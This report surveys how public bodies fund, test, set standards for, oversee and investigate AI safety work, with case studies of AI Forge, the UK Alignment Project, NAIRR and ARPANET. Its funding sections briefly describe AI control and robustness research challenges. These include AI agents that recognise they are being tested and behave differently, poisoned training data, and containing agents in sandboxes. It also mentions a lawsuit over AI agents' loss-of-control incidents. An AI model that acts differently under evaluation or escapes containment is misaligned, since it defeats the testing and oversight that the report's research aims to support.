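# Public institutions and AI safety: who can fund, test, set standards, oversee and investigate, and at which stage

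## The public bodies concerned and the stages of a project

Public institutions take part in AI safety at several stages of a model's life. Governments pay for research into how models fail, lend laboratories and computers, test models, write technical standards, restrict releases in some jurisdictions, buy AI systems for their own offices and investigate when something goes wrong. Private companies build the most capable models, so a government rarely controls every stage, and a public body with power at one stage may have none at the next.

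Most of the specialised bodies are young. In November 2023 the UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute, a government technical office that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Five other jurisdictions followed with similar offices, according to IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank brief. The British office is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name matches President Trump's order that federal departments write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial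 intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, so American documents about "SI systems" concern the same technology as before.

### Terms and borderline cases

A public body here means an organisation that a government or group of governments funds and can hold to account. Ministries, regulators, standards agencies and state laboratories are all public bodies. Winning a government contract does not make a company a public body.

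A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, but it keeps all the abilities that worried people about it.

AI safety work covers research, testing, rule-making and investigation meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. The early institutes interpreted the term fairly narrowly. According to IAPS, safety evaluations are central to the institutes' work. These evaluations test how a system behaves and what it can do, for instance when a user wants help with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. Some analysts objected that this focus leaves out fairness and bias, which other public bodies would then have to take up.

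A federally funded research and development centre, or FFRDC, is hard to classify as a public body because a contractor runs it, but it depends on federal support and works for a sponsoring agency. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 such centres under 12 US agencies, with over $31 billion of federally supported research in the 2024 fiscal year. The model dates from the Second World War and laboratories such as Los Alamos. Its main attraction is still that contractors are exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring, so a centre can recruit scientists whom a department might lose. Contracts run for up to five years at a time, but sponsors can renew them, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964.

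An FFRDC also has access to sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor does not. In exchange, it must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its activities fully to its sponsor, and it may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Under the governing procurement rule, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, agencies use these centres to apply private resources to tasks integral to the agencies' own mission. It therefore makes sense to count an FFRDC as a public body when it works for its sponsor, and the contractor that operates it as private. MITRE, a non-profit, is one such contractor, and NIST cited its experience operating FFRDCs as a reason for setting up two AI centres with it.

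Private standards organisations do work that has public effects, but no government commands them. The best known is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how the US government deliberately passed control of internet standards to private organisations. The IETF once turned down a US request to change its protocols to give the government lawful access to communications, partly because it judged that the change would harm network security. An agency under government orders could hardly have refused. Organisations like the IETF fall outside the definition of a public body even where a government has left a public task to them. Their standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them, which is one reason public bodies take such an interest in their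 content.

### From the research grant to the lawsuit

Years before a company trains a new frontier model, public agencies fund research on how such models go wrong and how to detect it. Governments can also supply the computers, and sometimes the secure laboratories, that researchers need and few universities can afford. Once the model exists, specialists test, for example, how much it helps a novice with dangerous chemistry and whether a user can persuade it to bypass its safeguards. Reliable test methods go into written standards, so that two laboratories examining the same model get comparable results. Then somebody decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what restrictions. Government departments may buy and use it. If it causes harm, or nearly does, investigators, prosecutors and courts get involved. California reached that last stage with OpenAI on 16 November 2026, when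 it sued the company over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July, as Linford reported in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (2026).

This gives seven stages: funding research, supplying facilities, testing, standard-setting, the release decision, public purchase and use, and response after release. Projects do not pass through them once and in order. A released model changes when its developer updates it or users connect it to new tools, and a safeguard that once worked may fail months later. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with three developers, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reflect this. They provide for evaluation before release, and Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* adds that they also support assessments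 after release. A government usually first gets access to a foreign open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, when it is released to the public. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Tests also lose value as models learn them, which sends work back to the research stage. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale's head of policy said models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that no model has seen. Scale sells evaluations and so has an interest in saying this, but any tester faces the same problem once a public test's questions are in the training data.

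One office often works at several stages because few people can test a frontier model, and those people also know most about how to write down a test method. IAPS lists research, standards and cooperation between governments, industry and society as the three core functions of the early institutes. CAISI's present remit, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is wider. The office evaluates models, helps to write guidelines, assists industry with voluntary standards and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. It must also guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Combining these jobs makes better use of scarce experts, but an office that both examines companies and defends their interests abroad has to balance two loyalties.

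### Four means

The political scientist Christopher Hood proposed in 1983 that governments have only four basic tools, and that every policy is some mixture of them. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a summary by the public-policy association IPPA, lists them as treasure (money and other goods to exchange), organisational capacity (people, skills, land, buildings and technology), nodality (a place at the centre of information networks) and authority (the official power to command or forbid). For a public body working on AI safety at any of these stages, the tools are money, facilities and expertise, access to information, and legal power.

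Money is the easiest resource to deploy but gives the least control over the result. A single grant can also have very different purposes. The award for the two MITRE centres, which was $20 million according to King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026), is meant both to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack and to speed up the use of AI in factories. Public bodies can also spend money on purchases and write conditions into the contracts. Facilities and expertise take longer to build, and a government that lets its specialists leave cannot quickly replace them.

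AI departs furthest from Hood's picture in access to information. He pictured a government at the centre of society's networks that knows things because everyone reports to it. With frontier models, a few companies hold the crucial knowledge. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, stresses how much depends on the kind of access. In a black-box test, the examiner sends the model questions and reads the answers, while white-box access lets the examiner look at the model's internal workings. Governments have one advantage over the companies, because some national-security tests draw on sensitive material that only authorised public bodies may handle.

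A public body can use legal power to compel actions that it could only encourage by other means, but only where a legislature has granted it that power. IPPA concedes that Hood's scheme simplifies a good deal. In practice, most bodies use two or more of the means together.

| Stage | Type of body | Current example | Main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research | Research funder or science agency | NIST, with its $20 million for two AI centres run with MITRE | Money |
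| Supplying facilities | National laboratory or public computing programme | UK–Canada partnership to share computing for AI safety research | Facilities and expertise |
| Testing | AI safety institute or security agency | UK AISI; CAISI, under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Expertise; access to information |
| Standard-setting | Standards agency, working with private standards organisations | NIST, through guidelines and help with voluntary standards | Expertise |
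| Release decision | Regulator | The European Commission's AI Office | Legal power; access to information |
| Public purchase and use | Government departments as customers | US federal departments, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation | Money, with conditions in the contract |
| Response after release | Investigators, prosecutors and courts | California, in its lawsuit against OpenAI | Legal power |

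The effect of a finding depends on the combination of means available to the public body that makes it. A public tester might discover that a new model recognises a chemistry question as potentially dangerous but answers it anyway. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem and found that they answered in most such cases. If the tester is an adviser like CAISI, it can tell the developer, alert other agencies and propose a repair. The developer may then fix the model, delay it or release it unchanged. Outsiders will hear of the finding only if someone publishes it, and the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The White House's framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the public could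 not read it.

If the European Commission's AI Office receives the same finding, the developer risks sanctions by ignoring it, even though the evidence is no stronger. The Office can request information from the company and apply sanctions to enforce the EU's AI Act. In American car safety, one agency both tests and regulates. The Associated Press points out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes the cars, publishes the data and sets the national standards.

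This does not mean that every adviser should become a regulator. A company may show more to an office that cannot punish it. IAPS describes the early institutes' ties to industry as productively close, but notes the worry that this closeness affects their impartiality. However, *AI Safety Institutes* says the AI Office has legal guarantees of access to models that institutes elsewhere often lack. Without such guarantees, an adviser has access only for as long as the company allows it.

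### What earlier technologies can show

Proposals for public oversight of AI rely heavily on precedent. People have called for an AI agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, or for a research pause like the one geneticists observed in the 1970s. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined four precedents: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already recommending their governance as a model for AI, and also because they differ in useful ways.

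His comparison considers whether each technology carried safety or security risks, had both civilian and military uses, posed high barriers to newcomers, and involved physical things that a government could control. Nuclear technology has all four features. Encryption carries risks and has both civilian and military uses, but almost anyone can develop it, and it involves little that a government could physically control. The internet had controllable hardware and, at its start, no obvious danger to human safety, and its barriers to entry fell over time. Genetic engineering, which Vermeer considers as it stood in the 1970s, carried risks and involved physical materials, but it had low barriers to entry and did not have both civilian and military uses.

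From this he draws three scenarios. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can watch, parts of the nuclear model may suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments could fund promising work and leave most governance to private communities, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering, where trusted institutions helped researchers agree on limits, and he warns against repeating the American attempt to contain encryption with export controls. He concludes that no single model fits all AI, though each may help with the kinds of AI that share its features.

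The same model can move from one scenario to another within a day. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which makes it similar to the nuclear case. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and the problem becomes much more like encryption.

The study's design also limits how widely its lessons apply. Four cases cannot show which feature caused a success or a failure, and Vermeer says his list of features is incomplete. Because he chose technologies that were already prominent in the AI debate, he left out others with long records of public inspection, such as aircraft and medicines. Some of his judgements also reflect the situation in 2024, when he doubted that a pause in AI development could hold without agreement on the risks but allowed that a serious incident might change this. The incidents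 behind California's lawsuit may or may not have that effect.

A historical case can show that a public body once managed a particular job, what steps and powers it used, and what happened when it failed, but not that the same arrangement would work for software that its makers revise every few months. Comparisons are easier to justify when they cover one job at a time. The Human Genome Project can inform questions about research funding, aircraft certification questions about who examines a product before release, and the COVID-19 vaccines questions about what a government gains by promising to buy. Each technology needs to resemble AI only in the conditions that made the job possible. For aircraft, those conditions include a regulator with the legal power to keep a plane on the ground.

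## Funding safety research

A company funds research when it expects to earn more from the result than the work costs, which is not the case for much safety research. If one developer publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every competitor can use it for free, and most of the people it protects will never be that developer's customers. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the general argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He reasoned that markets underinvest in research because the results are uncertain and the inventor captures only part of their value, while charging for knowledge stops people from using it. He concluded that governments, or other bodies not run for profit, would have to fund some of it.

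American agencies now make a version of this case for AI. In June 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, announced a joint programme called AI Forge. NSF justified it by arguing that private industry neglects many AI problems important to national security because they have no immediate commercial use. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of conference slides, the programme's manager wrote that "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026).

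Developers have a commercial reason to fund some safety research, but clearly not all of it. They spend heavily on making models follow instructions, because customers won't pay for an assistant that ignores them. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, the technique that turned raw language models into usable products, grew partly out of safety research. Liability is another incentive. Now that California has sued OpenAI over loss-of-control incidents, any developer has an obvious financial reason to contain its AI agents better. Private money is much harder to find for work that examines a competitor's model, or that might show that a planned product should not be released.

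Developers' spending on safety is hard to establish because outsiders have no audited figures, and the developers' promises are a poor substitute. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a research fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from its supporters and partners, according to VOI's *Artificial Intelligence Security Forum Launches First Director, Chris Meserole*.

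Developers have given more to other causes. In October 2026 eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's pledge is well over twenty times the £5.6 million it gave to the main British fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The two gifts are not strictly comparable, because the American one consists of OpenAI's own products and introduces them to federal agencies. But the difference in size is roughly what Arrow's argument predicts, because companies give more readily when a gift also brings in business. Developers may well spend far more than either sum on in-house safety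 work. The case for public money is therefore strongest for research that outsiders can check and everyone can use.

### Reviewed grants

Public agencies traditionally fund research through peer-reviewed grants. An agency names a subject, researchers propose questions to study, and other specialists judge the proposals. For example, in the 2026 round of the Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), three military research offices published subject areas and received 451 short papers. Reviewers screened these for merit, asked for 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. Awards average about $7.5 million over five years, and the later instalments depend on progress and continued funding from Congress.

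One of the winning teams wants to make AI more dependable by combining machine learning, which copes well with messy data, with systems that reason from explicit rules. It will publish its software as open source. The planned trials include emergency response (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 generally lets American universities keep patents from federally funded work, with a licence for the government.

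A grant of this kind protects researchers if an official's enthusiasm fades. It also commits them to a plan that runs until 2031, in a field where a new frontier model appears every few months. Smaller grants reduce the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asks applicants for research that would not happen without the money. This makes the economic argument a condition of entry, though reviewers have little means of checking a claim that every applicant has reason to make.

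### The programme manager

DARPA, by contrast, relies on program managers, who usually come from universities or industry for three to five years. The Pentagon founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. A manager picks a technical goal, persuades the agency's leadership to back it, chooses the teams and can stop funding a team that misses a milestone. Reviewers advise the manager, who does not have to follow their ranking. Before getting a budget, a manager must still answer questions written by George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, including what is new in the approach, who will care if it succeeds, and what tests will show whether it has. This arrangement is quick and depends heavily on one person's judgement.

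AI Forge keeps the manager and the short deadlines but shares the decisions among more institutions. DARPA leads, NSF is co-leader, and CAISI works closely with both. The research questions came from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out the 15 resulting challenges, which the agencies will revise every six months.

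| Research area | The five challenges in each |
|---|---|
| AI interpretability: understanding why a system acts as it does | Trace decisions to causes inside the model; find what caused a failure after a long series of interactions, without seeing inside; automate explanations without making them misleading; follow an agent's plans, tool use and memory; evaluate AI-made science that exceeds human expertise |
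| AI control: keeping a system within its operators' intent | Build models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help; record where every component came from; contain agents in secure sandboxes; correct an agent while it is running; design tests that predict behaviour in real use |
| Adversarial robustness: working properly under deliberate attack | Resist poisoned training data; defend against attackers that learn and adapt; protect groups of agents when an attacker controls some of them; secure models that keep learning after release; measure robustness credibly |

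Most of these problems would matter as much in a hospital as in a military headquarters. For instance, the test-design challenge deals with agents that recognize they are being tested and behave accordingly, which also undermines civilian evaluations. But DARPA's needs shape the questions it asks. In the challenge on models that keep learning, it assumes that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks only how to secure such systems. A researcher who suspects that armed forces should not use these models at all would need another funder.

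*About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, describes the selection procedure. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, publishes the call for proposals. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, in a summary of at most five pages. Riverside passes the proposals to a governing council, which invites some of the teams to present on a pitch day and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates the contracts. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council. The results should carry a permissive open-source licence so that other universities and all the developers can use them.

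Only US universities and military academies can take part. The rules exclude staff of national laboratories and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their time on it. Twelve months is a short project for what the agencies call foundational research, especially as a team may spend part of the year hiring. Calls for proposals open every six months, which partly makes up for this because a rejected team can revise its idea and try again.

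The sums have been modest, and the planned size of awards has changed. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. It then capped project budgets in the first cycle at $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing, which applicants had to estimate separately. In October the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) gave a figure of $40 million for AI Forge in a release reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, but did not specify a period or divide the cost between agencies. If all of it went to projects at the first cycle's cap, it would pay for 26.

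Universities were keen, and DARPA counted nearly 130 responses to its request. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published outcomes. The first call had closed by then, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed no date for the next one.

Britain modelled its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on DARPA and opened it in January 2023 with £800 million for its first years. Parliament explicitly allowed it to back research with a high risk of failure and left it outside freedom-of-information law. One of its first programmes was Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million, under the mathematician David Dalrymple. Dalrymple wanted mathematical proof of safety, whereas safety testers usually try an AI model on many cases and hope that these include the dangerous ones. People would first write a formal model of a real-world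 system, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way of running the grid, with a proof that the grid would stay within those limits. A program simple enough for people to trust would check the proof and reject any plan that failed.

A proof of this kind covers only the formal model, so even a valid proof will not help if the model leaves out a way in which the real grid can fail. Writing accurate models was therefore as large a part of the job as building the AI. The original plan had separate strands for the mathematical tools, the machine learning and trials in real industries. ARIA has since shifted the programme's focus towards the mathematical tools, because commercial models have become far better at writing formal proofs since it began. A programme director can make such a change mid-programme, which a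 team on a five-year grant would find difficult. But outsiders have little information with which to judge whether the director was right, especially as the agency is exempt from the usual disclosure law.

### The pooled fund

UK AISI's Alignment Project collects money from governments, companies and charities and distributes it as one fund. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK Research and Innovation, ARIA and the Canadian AI Safety Institute backed it from the start, alongside Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million.

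UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two broad goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. Within those goals, researchers choose their own questions. Over 800 applications came in, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty succeeded, in eight countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.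 The success rate was below 8%, which is better than in the MURI competition but still low enough to suggest that the limit was money rather than a lack of willing researchers.

The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers. Some recipients are not long-standing AI safety researchers. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI control, including what a system should be made to forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which they hope could let developers predict what kind of model they will get. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language. Some results may become privately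 owned, because the project also offers investment from its private funders for commercial alignment work.

A pooled fund can raise more than any one member would give, but its future is not secure. In February the British government promised a second funding round for the summer. By August applications were still closed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants were possible. It gave no reason. The change matters considerably to a doctoral student or small non-profit that had planned around the summer round.

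### When developers pay for research on their own models

OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. The institute that runs the fund also tests frontier models, so one of its larger partners is a company whose products it examines. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, defended the contribution by saying that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. The money can pay for such teams, but their independence depends on what the funder can influence afterwards.

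The best evidence on how funders influence research findings comes from medicine. In their 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results about 27% more often, and ordinary measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Those sponsors were often directly involved in trials of their own products, whereas a donor to a pooled fund is less involved in the research. Even so, bias in safety research can also enter through the choice of question and comparison, where a reviewer checking the methods will not see it.

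AI companies helped to define the 15 challenges in AI Forge, and Marge shows them as the forum's scientific advisory board. DARPA told universities that experts from frontier companies might see their submissions. On its programme page, the agency also advertises AI Forge to companies as a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. A university team that hopes for access to a company's models, or for jobs for its students, may hesitate to propose work that would embarrass that company.

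It still makes sense to involve the companies, because they know which failures occur in practice, control models that academics can otherwise study only from outside, and would have to adopt any new method. AI Forge's main safeguards are a governing council under DARPA and NSF, which selects the projects, and open licences, which stop a sponsor from suppressing a result it dislikes. In the Alignment Project, having multiple funders and outside reviewers reduces any one donor's influence.

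The reviewers can have interests of their own. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded LawZero, one of the grant winners. Another board member works for Google DeepMind. Experts without such ties are nearly impossible to find in a small field, and Bengio may have had no part in the decision. The institute could briefly explain whether the advisory board took part in selection and when members had to withdraw, but it did not do so in its announcement.

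The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has had a stricter arrangement since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers fund it in roughly equal parts. One expert committee chooses the studies, and a separate one, which has no role in choosing or supervising them, reviews the results. In the late 1990s industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had independent scientists reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 they confirmed the finding. An organisation can therefore take an industry's money and still publish findings the industry dislikes, provided that neither government nor industry sponsors have a part in choosing the studies or judging the results.

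### From ARPANET to the commercial internet

ARPANET is the best-known success of the programme-manager model. In 1966 Robert Taylor ran the computing office of ARPA, as DARPA was then called. He needed three terminals in his office because the three research computers he funded could not communicate with each other. He asked the agency's director for money to connect such machines and received about $1 million. No committee of universities had asked for a network, and some of the researchers disliked the idea of sharing their computers. Taylor recruited Lawrence Roberts to manage the project, and the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman won the contract for the switching machines. On 29 October 1969 a computer in Los Angeles sent the first message over ARPANET to another near San Francisco. By the end of the year the network connected four sites.

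ARPA wanted to invent networks rather than run one, so in the early 1970s it offered ARPANET to the telephone company AT&T, which declined because the technology did not suit the way it ran its business. In 1975 the agency, by then renamed DARPA, handed daily operation to the Defense Communications Agency, which freed DARPA's managers to work on the harder problem of connecting different networks. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn had published a design for this in 1974, and DARPA paid for its development and for a version in the Unix operating system that universities used. On 1 January 1983 every computer on ARPANET had to switch to the new protocols, TCP/IP. Later that year the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network, which left ARPANET to researchers.

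Most universities still had no connection, because ARPANET served institutions with defence contracts. In 1981 NSF gave about $5 million to CSNET, a cheaper network for computer science departments. In 1986 it opened NSFNET, a backbone (the main long-distance links of a network) that joined its supercomputer centres at 56 kilobits per second. Traffic soon overwhelmed it. NSF then chose a partnership of the Michigan university network Merit, IBM and the telephone company MCI to build a faster backbone, which was running by July 1988 at more than 25 times the speed. DARPA shut ARPANET down in 1990.

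NSF brought a network that began as a military experiment to a mass public. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997) puts its spending on the network programme at $200 million between 1986 and 1995. The paper also points to the conditions NSF attached. The network had to use TCP/IP, and universities that received money for a connection had to make it available to all qualified users on campus. NSF barred commercial traffic from its backbone but encouraged the regional networks to find paying customers elsewhere. Companies therefore built their own long-distance lines, as NSF had intended.

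The last handover was more contentious. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a company, ANS, to run the backbone, and ANS began to sell commercial access over the same lines. Rivals complained that public money was giving it an unfair advantage, and a House subcommittee took up the matter in 1992. Congress relaxed the limits on commercial use that year. NSF paid for new exchange points where competing networks could pass traffic to one another, and gave regional networks temporary help to buy their connections from private suppliers. It retired its backbone on 30 April 1995. The industry was now competitive, and NSF no longer had a network through which it could impose conditions.

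Security had a low priority in the internet's design from the start, more because of the sponsor's aims than carelessness. David Clark, one of the chief designers, listed those aims in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The main goal was to connect existing networks, followed by seven others. The first of the seven was survival when parts of the network failed, and the last was accounting for its use. Protection against hostile users was not on the list. The early users were a few hundred researchers who mostly knew one another. Encryption was also difficult to include, because computers were slow and much of the best work was secret. Cerf later recalled that he had worked with the National Security Agency on a protected version of the internet in the 1970s but could not share the classified technology with his university colleagues.

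On 2 November 1988, a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. By common estimates it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of those on the internet. No organisation had the job of coordinating a response, so administrators telephoned one another. Within weeks DARPA funded a permanent emergency team at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development centre at Carnegie Mellon University. By then TCP/IP was running on tens of thousands of machines, and any protection that changed the protocols needed the agreement of everyone who used them.

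## Supplying laboratories, computers and shared facilities

A grant pays a researcher's salary but may not supply anything to experiment on. To study how a frontier model learns to deceive its users, a university team may need thousands of specialised chips, legally protected data, the model's weights and a secure room to keep the weights in. Companies hold most of the chips and nearly all the weights. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) proposed a consortium under DARPA and NSF to which companies would contribute computing credits and access to models in return for early use of the results. A year later, the two agencies announced AI Forge, which has much in common with the proposal.

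Public bodies are better placed to supply computers, secure buildings and sensitive data than frontier model weights. Science agencies and national laboratories own large computers. Defence agencies and national laboratories own most of the secure buildings, and health agencies keep medical records that no company could lawfully publish. In the US, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have led work on a secure branch of the national computing programme for such data, according to Wombatech's copy of the programme's website. Governments have almost no frontier model weights, so outside researchers use open-weight models or whatever access a developer grants them.

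### Getting time on a public machine

Through that programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), NSF mostly matches researchers with computing time, data and software lent by agencies and companies. The programme began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. By autumn 2025 it had served more than 400 research teams and had 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*.

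Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot must work in the United States and submit a proposal of no more than three pages. According to the pilot's introduction for users, at least two reviewers judge each proposal, in rounds held about once a month, and a committee with a member from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines. A request that arrives by the 15th usually gets a decision by the end of the following month, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the machine is full, the project moves to another. Smaller start-up requests take two weeks. Some companies also collaborate closely with selected projects, in what the NAIRR Pilot (2025) calls deep partnerships. These could suit a team that needs a company's engineers, but perhaps not one that plans to criticise the company's products.

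The NAIRR Pilot's first call emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". The programme has since supported work in fields as varied as agriculture and drug discovery, and it reserves no fixed share for safety.

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run a national operations centre (Bruch, 2026). The award covers coordination and support but not research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR will therefore still depend on what its partners choose to lend.

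The CREATE AI Act would give the programme a basis in law. The Senate version (U.S. Senate, *CREATE AI Act*, 2026) would give NSF a year to establish the programme and require it to offer some free access. Universities, non-profits, federal agencies, federally funded research and development centres and federally funded small businesses could use it. The bill reserves nothing for safety research. It also authorises no particular sum, so the programme's size would depend on later budgets even if the bill passed.

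A House committee approved its own version of the CREATE AI Act by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the AI bills from that committee had reached the House floor, though Representative Jay Obernolte thought a combined bill might get a vote in December. In late November House Republicans still hoped to pass their AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that have not become law by then lapse. The CREATE AI Act would have a fair chance if its supporters reintroduced it, because it has sponsors in both parties. One of them, the Democrat Don Beyer, also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, according to Lau, Frame and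 colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Britain owns the main machines in its AI Research Resource, which are Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, allocates time through competitions, and in 2025 it also had a simpler route for projects needing up to 10,000 GPU-hours. UK AISI, the government's own institute, has priority access, which gives it a reliable claim on the machines for safety research, while academic safety researchers compete with applicants from every other field.

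The European Union's AI factories are supercomputing centres with support staff. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, had selected 19 of them by October 2025. Their main users are start-ups and small companies, which can request up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast-track procedure and more through a fuller review. Academics apply through separate calls. The factories exist mainly to make European industry more competitive, and they have no published quota for safety research.

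### How far an allocation goes

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that most AI runs on. Eight chips running for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours.

The commercial grants site Granted AI, which is only a rough guide, values NAIRR awards at about $30,000 to $500,000 per project. At $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, a plausible commercial price in 2025, those awards would buy 12,000 to 200,000 hours. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), by the cloud company Voltage Park, puts the company's contribution to the whole programme at one million H100 hours.

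Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, with up to 16,384 chips running at once. The training run used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or some 13 times as many. At Meta's rate, that would take roughly 400 million H100 hours.

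| Computing | H100 hours | Time on Meta's 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small NAIRR award | 12,000 | 44 minutes |
| Large NAIRR award | 200,000 | 12 hours |
| Voltage Park's whole contribution | 1 million | 2.5 days |
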